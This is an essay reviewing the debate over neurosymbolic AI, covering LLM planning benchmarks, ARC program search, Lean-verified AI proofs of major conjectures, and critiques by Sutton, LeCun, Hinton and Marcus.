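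Some later models hardly need the loop on the original tests. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems unaided. GPT-5.4 solved only 33% unaided, but 100% when it translated the problems for a conventional planner and used error messages to correct its translations. The exact figures are uncertain, because each run covered 50 problems and another LLM graded the answers. On a hard set of Sokoban problems, however, having to use a planner lowered Gemini-2.5-flash's score from 78% to 20%.

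In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test with stricter grading. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the original test. The LLMs had no tools, and a validator checked every plan afterwards. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

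| System | Solved with ordinary names, of 360 | Solved with disguised names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so memory may have helped it there. But in the four it never recognized, it lost only seven problems in total. It remained well behind Scorpion Maidu in some domains. On Rovers, a resource-management domain, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

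The claim that LLMs cannot plan is therefore out of date, at least for puzzles with fully stated rules. Kambhampati's argument for outside checkers has held up better, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of the problems and it took a validator to identify the wrong plans. A conventional planner returns no plan if it runs out of time. It also runs on a single processor core and uses far less energy than an LLM.

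### Program search and AlexNot

François Chollet, the designer of ARC, proposes a search over programs. The system looks for a short program that turns each example input grid into its output grid, then runs it on the new grid. If programs are built from 50 basic operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, there are 50⁵, or about 312 million, sequences of five operations. Chollet would have a neural network guess which ones are worth trying, much as AlphaProof's network suggests tactics. The example grids serve as an imperfect verifier, because a wrong program may happen to fit all of them.

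In ARC Prize's report on o3's high score, Chollet suggested that o3 was doing something similar, but searching over chains of reasoning in words instead of programs in code. This was a guess, since OpenAI had not published the method. Valmeekam and colleagues speculated similarly about o1, comparing it to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Even if Chollet was right, a computer cannot run a chain of words and check it against the examples, as it can with a program.

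Nicky Case and Nora Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tried program search with no neural network. Their solver, AlexNot, evolves a population of programs and favours those that describe the examples most compactly, so a short program with few errors beats a long one that lists special cases. Pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, on which people average 60%. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035.

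Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 ARC contest, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The best contest score in 2025 was 24%. The two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the size of AlexNot's contribution is unclear. But AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the contest's computing time for NVARC. Case and Danger do not want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

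### Robots and small data

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a 2026 study by Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz of robots solving the Tower of Hanoi. The study compared a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner with two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn images and instructions into movements. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better neural model 34%. With four blocks, a version new to all the systems, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both neural models failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

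Marcus takes the four-block result as evidence that the neural models cannot generalize. As in the Apple study, though, accumulated slips might explain much of it. The three-block puzzle takes seven moves and the four-block puzzle takes 15. If every move is equally likely to succeed, a robot that completes the first 34% of the time will complete the second with probability 0.34 to the power 15/7, or about 10%, even if it knows the rule perfectly. As Marcus himself points out, the study is also limited because the researchers built the hybrid for this task. It shows that a planner helps a great deal when someone knows in advance what needs planning, but not how a general robot would find that out.

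Hybrids can also learn from less data. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, uses a neural network to recognize objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Mao says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many. The hybrid still reaches 92% accuracy with a hundredth as many examples.

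### The case for formal mathematics

In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) make a narrower case, about mathematics. They see two obstacles to training LLMs on ordinary mathematical text. Worked solutions become scarce beyond school level and do not exist for new research problems. Advanced problems also tend to require a proof, which is much harder to grade than a numerical answer.

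A formal language such as Lean helps with both. A model can attempt problems that have no known solution and learn from the attempts that Lean accepts, as AlphaProof did. Unlike a calculator, Lean can express and check a very wide range of statements. Yang and colleagues hope the same methods will make it cheaper to prove that software and hardware work correctly, which is now too expensive for most products.

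They called formal reasoning "indispensable" for further progress in AI mathematics, but saw it as a complement to informal reasoning in words. AlphaProof Nexus, which runs an LLM and Lean in a loop, fits that description well.

### How widely the view is shared

Belle and Marcus make the broadest claim. They call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church" and consider it likely necessary for progress, but not sufficient. One of their arguments is that sound reasoning still holds when the names in a problem change, whereas LLMs struggle with slight variations on familiar problems. They conclude that AI needs a logical solver separate from the LLM. Their evidence on planning comes from a 2022 study of much weaker models. Corrêa and colleagues tested the same point on newer models using disguised problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by only 6%, while GPT-5's fell by a quarter, so the weakness remains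 but no longer looks like a fixed property of LLMs.

The breadth of the term "neurosymbolic" is also a problem. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. They also consider AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, to be in the spirit of neurosymbolic AI because its design includes geometric constraints. If the term covers all of this, it is hard to think of a successful system that would be evidence against their position.

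Many researchers share their general outlook. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. According to Scientific American, the vast majority said no, and most thought that AI would need to make heavy use of symbolic methods. The survey shows that Marcus is far from isolated, but it records only opinions, which the members gave before Corrêa and colleagues published their results.

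### Disagreements within the camp

Neurosymbolic researchers disagree about whether an LLM should be at the centre of the system. Kambhampati uses one to propose ideas, and Kautz now works on giving LLMs formal reasoning tools. D'Avila Garcez would prefer smaller networks that people can extract knowledge from. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks it is pointless to simply connect an LLM to a symbolic engine. He cites an experiment in which GPT-3 translated a sentence into Cyc's logical language and produced convincing nonsense, including a date that touches a blue object. He wants a "conductor" that decides when to use each part. But GPT-3 is a poor guide to current models. GPT-5.4 translated Mystery Blocksworld well enough for a planner to solve every problem.

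Researchers also disagree about where the symbols should come from. Cyc's staff wrote more than 25 million facts and rules by hand. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, says that turning common sense into mathematics in this way was "almost surely a bad idea", because everyday rules have so many exceptions. Mao hopes that machines will invent symbols people have never thought of. Kambhampati's group takes a middle course, with an LLM drafting the description of a domain and experts correcting it. The choice matters for the wider debate because the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a leading critic, objects to symbolic components largely because people craft them by hand.

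They also have different goals. Marcus and d'Avila Garcez want both AGI and reliability, Kambhampati mainly wants plans with guarantees, and Kaelbling will use any method that makes her robots better. The case for reliability is easier to defend than the claim that AGI requires symbolic components. Each new skill that an LLM learns without such components counts against that claim, but the case for reliability does not depend on LLMs staying weak. A hospital or an airline would have reason to check the plans even of a model that is right 97% of the time.

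## The opposing case, and the evidence on the points in dispute

The best-known argument against Marcus's programme comes from Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI systems with less built-in knowledge and more computing power have repeatedly overtaken those built around human insights. In 2025 he told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

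Sutton's essay recommends two general methods, learning and search. Since symbolic systems are often search programs, his argument is more against hand-written knowledge than against symbols. Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a search through legal moves, and AlphaProof did something similar with Lean tactics. Cyc, with its hand-written facts and rules, is a much better example of what Sutton warns against. But AlphaProof's later history supports Sutton, since a general LLM working with Lean made the specially trained prover optional.

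Yann LeCun's objection concerns how networks learn. He has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. The difficulty is that training relies on gradients, which measure how the error *L* would change if a weight *w* changed slightly. Suppose a network computes a score *z*, and a logical rule then outputs *h*(*z*), which is 1 (true) if *z* is at least 0 and 0 (false) otherwise. By the chain rule,

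$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\, h'(z)\, \frac{\partial z}{\partial w}$$

The middle factor is 0 everywhere except at *z* = 0, where it is undefined. A small change in the weight almost never changes the output, so training has no information about which way to adjust the weight.

One way around this is to use degrees of truth, as in the earlier example of the rule that cats are animals. Raising the value of "this is an animal" from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the rule's value from 0.3 to 0.4, which gives the network a gradient to learn from. Another way is to keep the symbolic program outside the network and learn only from its results. AlphaProof didn't need a gradient through Lean, because it learned from whether Lean accepted each proof. LeCun's objection is therefore a problem for researchers who want exact logic inside a network, but it has little bearing on AlphaProof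 or on an LLM that runs code.

Geoffrey Hinton was more dismissive. According to Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Hinton told a G7 audience in 2018 that combining neural networks with symbols was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside".

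Marcus replies that OpenAI began putting programs inside in 2023, when it gave its LLMs a Python interpreter, and that the results improved. He also denies ever wanting to abandon deep learning, which he described in 2018 as one tool among many. This is a good answer to Hinton's wording but is less effective against the idea behind it, because the LLM itself writes the programs that the interpreter runs. Nobody has to write rules about each subject by hand, the practice that Hinton and Sutton both thought hopeless.

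### Does finding a proof require symbolic search?

DeepMind's silver medal at the 2024 olympiad relied on symbolic engines throughout. In 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score with systems that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Each scored 35 points out of 42, with full marks on five of the six problems. DeepMind's system, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, worked under the same conditions as the contestants, and nobody translated the problems into a formal language for it.

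In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and Davis called the results "awfully impressive" but complained that neither company had explained how its system worked. OpenAI said its system was an LLM predicting the next token, improved by new general-purpose techniques. Marcus and Davis doubted that it was a standard LLM, because its proofs read like the mutterings of an unpractised speaker, whereas earlier LLMs wrote smoothly. Style is weak evidence, since an LLM trained mainly to get answers right might well write like that. Marcus and Davis also mentioned a report by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who got Gemini 2.5 Pro, an existing model, to solve the same five problems as the companies' systems by prompting it in several stages. Two of the problems required specific hints.

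Marcus and Davis doubted that olympiad success would lead directly to research. They dismissed as "pure fantasy" former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's forecast that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Ten months later, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September 2026, OpenAI followed with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Whether or not these systems count as world-class mathematicians, Schmidt's forecast was much closer to the truth than Marcus and Davis allowed.

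Some of this work seems to have used Lean only after the discovery. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the unit distance proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that its models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October, and that a Lean version followed the next day. The models may still have tested individual steps in Lean or Python while searching for the proof.

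More is known about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's statement, which explains the discovery through mathematical ideas. The work started from a method Stepanov had used on a simpler related problem. That method relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function hits zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge found a simplified setting in which two ideas combined to get around this, and Claude then worked out much of the full argument. To study a sum over numbers up to *X* that keeps track of the primes, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* transformations called theta lifts, each imitating multiplicity.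 Alpöge mentions the formal proof separately, writing that he and Claude "have also formalized the arguments".

Lean may still have helped with the search. Anthropic says that writing Lean "seems to help Claude prove novel results", and that Claude often formalizes parts of an argument while still working on it. Claude uses these fragments to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations. Lean is a symbolic system that provides useful feedback here, but the LLM decides what to try, whereas in AlphaProof's tree search a symbolic program organized the whole exploration.

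Lean's contribution to trust in the proof is much clearer. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted every step. Without Lean, mathematicians would have had to check tens of thousands of pages written by a model that can sound confident when it is wrong.

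A Lean check confirms the theorem, but it does not necessarily confirm the written proof that people read. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is proved either way, but anyone who wants to learn from the written argument has to check it separately.

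### The forecast about formalizing proofs

In May 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet about when AGI would arrive. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he named five things that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. The fifth was converting "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" into a form that a computer could verify. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that supporters had raised the stake to $500,000 and that Musk had not replied.

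By late 2026 Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and built on decades of other work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to formalize the proof in Lean, which people expected to take years. Dozens of Claude agents completed their formalization in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only mathematical help came from Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, who occasionally told them what to work on next.

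Formalizing one proof does not mean that any proof can be formalized automatically, and this one took about six billion tokens of output. But few published proofs depend on as much advanced mathematics as Wiles's, so most should be easier to formalize. Buzzard called the result "a big step towards automatic formalization of the modern mathematical literature".

The forecast's wording leaves some room for argument, because many published proofs contain gaps or errors, and no system can faithfully formalize an invalid proof. Manifold's prediction market question *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* sets a more practical standard, under which the forecast is wrong if an AI can formalize at least 75% of the mathematical proofs posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2029. Traders gave this an 83% chance even before the Fermat result. Marcus's forecast has three years left,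 but it will probably be wrong on this point.

### What counts as neurosymbolic?

Marcus argued in July 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him, because both did better with symbolic tools. In one of his examples, ChatGPT, apparently working without code, filled a small crossword grid with five words across and reported that the fourth word down was "REACT", but the letters spelled "RCRCT". When o3 wrote code for a similar task, it built a valid grid faster than Marcus could have by hand.

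Marcus's main evidence was a chart from Grok 4's launch showing scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. Without tools, the model gained less and less from more computing power, while adding tools raised its score sharply. Marcus called the chart "one of the most vindicating things I have ever seen". It is good evidence that tools help, but weaker evidence that symbolic reasoning does, because "tools" can include web search, which supplies missing facts.

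Marcus made a stronger claim in April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He pointed to a central component with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions, which he compared to classical symbolic AI.

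These numbers show that Claude Code has a complicated harness, the ordinary software that runs a model's tools, manages its context and controls its loop of actions, but they don't show that the harness does the reasoning. An email program also contains many if-then branches. Marcus wrote in his 2025 essay that all of the world's software relies on symbol manipulation, and by that standard any LLM inside an app is neurosymbolic. A reader of the Claude Code post wrote that OpenAI was already using simple text matching to filter GPT-3's output. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter wrote that if access to Python counts, AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

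Marcus has a reasonable defence. He did not invent the definition, and he quotes François Chollet, who said that combining an LLM with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic. Asked why he saw the labs' use of harnesses as a failure, Marcus answered that he didn't. He also doesn't think an interpreter attached to an LLM will be enough for AGI. The interpreter runs code exactly, but the LLM may write the wrong code, especially for unfamiliar problems. He wants closer integration and explicit cognitive models. His position is coherent, but the success of Claude Code does little to support it, because Claude Code has the loose kind of integration he considers inadequate.

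A fairer way to divide the credit between model and tools is to change each while holding the other fixed. In La Malfa and colleagues' planning tests, a conventional planner greatly helped GPT-5.4 on disguised block puzzles but badly hurt Gemini-2.5-flash on Sokoban. The harness also mattered in the Fermat project. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of one another's work. The agents succeeded after Peng's team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that stores every theorem statement in a graph showing which results depend on which. Marcus has been asking for something close to this kind of explicit, shared record since 2001.

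The model matters at least as much. AlphaProof Nexus solved none of its nine Erdős problems when Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced its model with smaller Gemini models. Marcus offers no such comparison for Claude Code, so his claim that scaling was not responsible for its success is unsupported.

### Do the gains extend beyond mathematics?

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have succeeded alone. The work had also depended on Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds or thousands of people had built over several years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He likened the result to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over chess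 champion Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force "that didn't generalize to all that much else".

Marcus cited a reported length of 250,000 pages as a sign that the proof was inelegant. The figure came from Alpöge's announcement, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later said it was a joke. The proof is actually about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

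Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance was important, although Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But other results have needed much less help. Torres cites a Quanta report that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October 2026 each came from a single prompt.

The Deep Blue comparison fits Lean and Mathlib better than it fits Claude. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the Fermat proof came from a general-purpose model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. A general-purpose model is not necessarily equally good at everything. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

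Marcus also noted that Anthropic's stock had barely moved. This is weak evidence about the system's abilities, because a theorem about prime numbers brings in no revenue whether or not the system that found it is good at other things.

The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much more alarming conclusion from the same proof. Mowshowitz quotes his view that the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including work on AI itself. Yudkowsky and Marcus agree that AI advances fastest where someone can check the answers, but they disagree about how widely that condition applies.

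Freelance work is a useful test of progress outside formally verifiable fields, because no program can check exactly whether a design or a video meets a client's needs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable still falls short on most projects, so Marcus is right that mathematics is ahead. But a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to fields with a formal verifier.

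Forecasting has improved quickly too. AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a separate comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, the gap had been 20 points. No verifier can check a forecast when it is made, but events eventually settle the question, so developers can train and test their systems on past cases. A field can therefore provide useful feedback without a verifier as exact as Lean.
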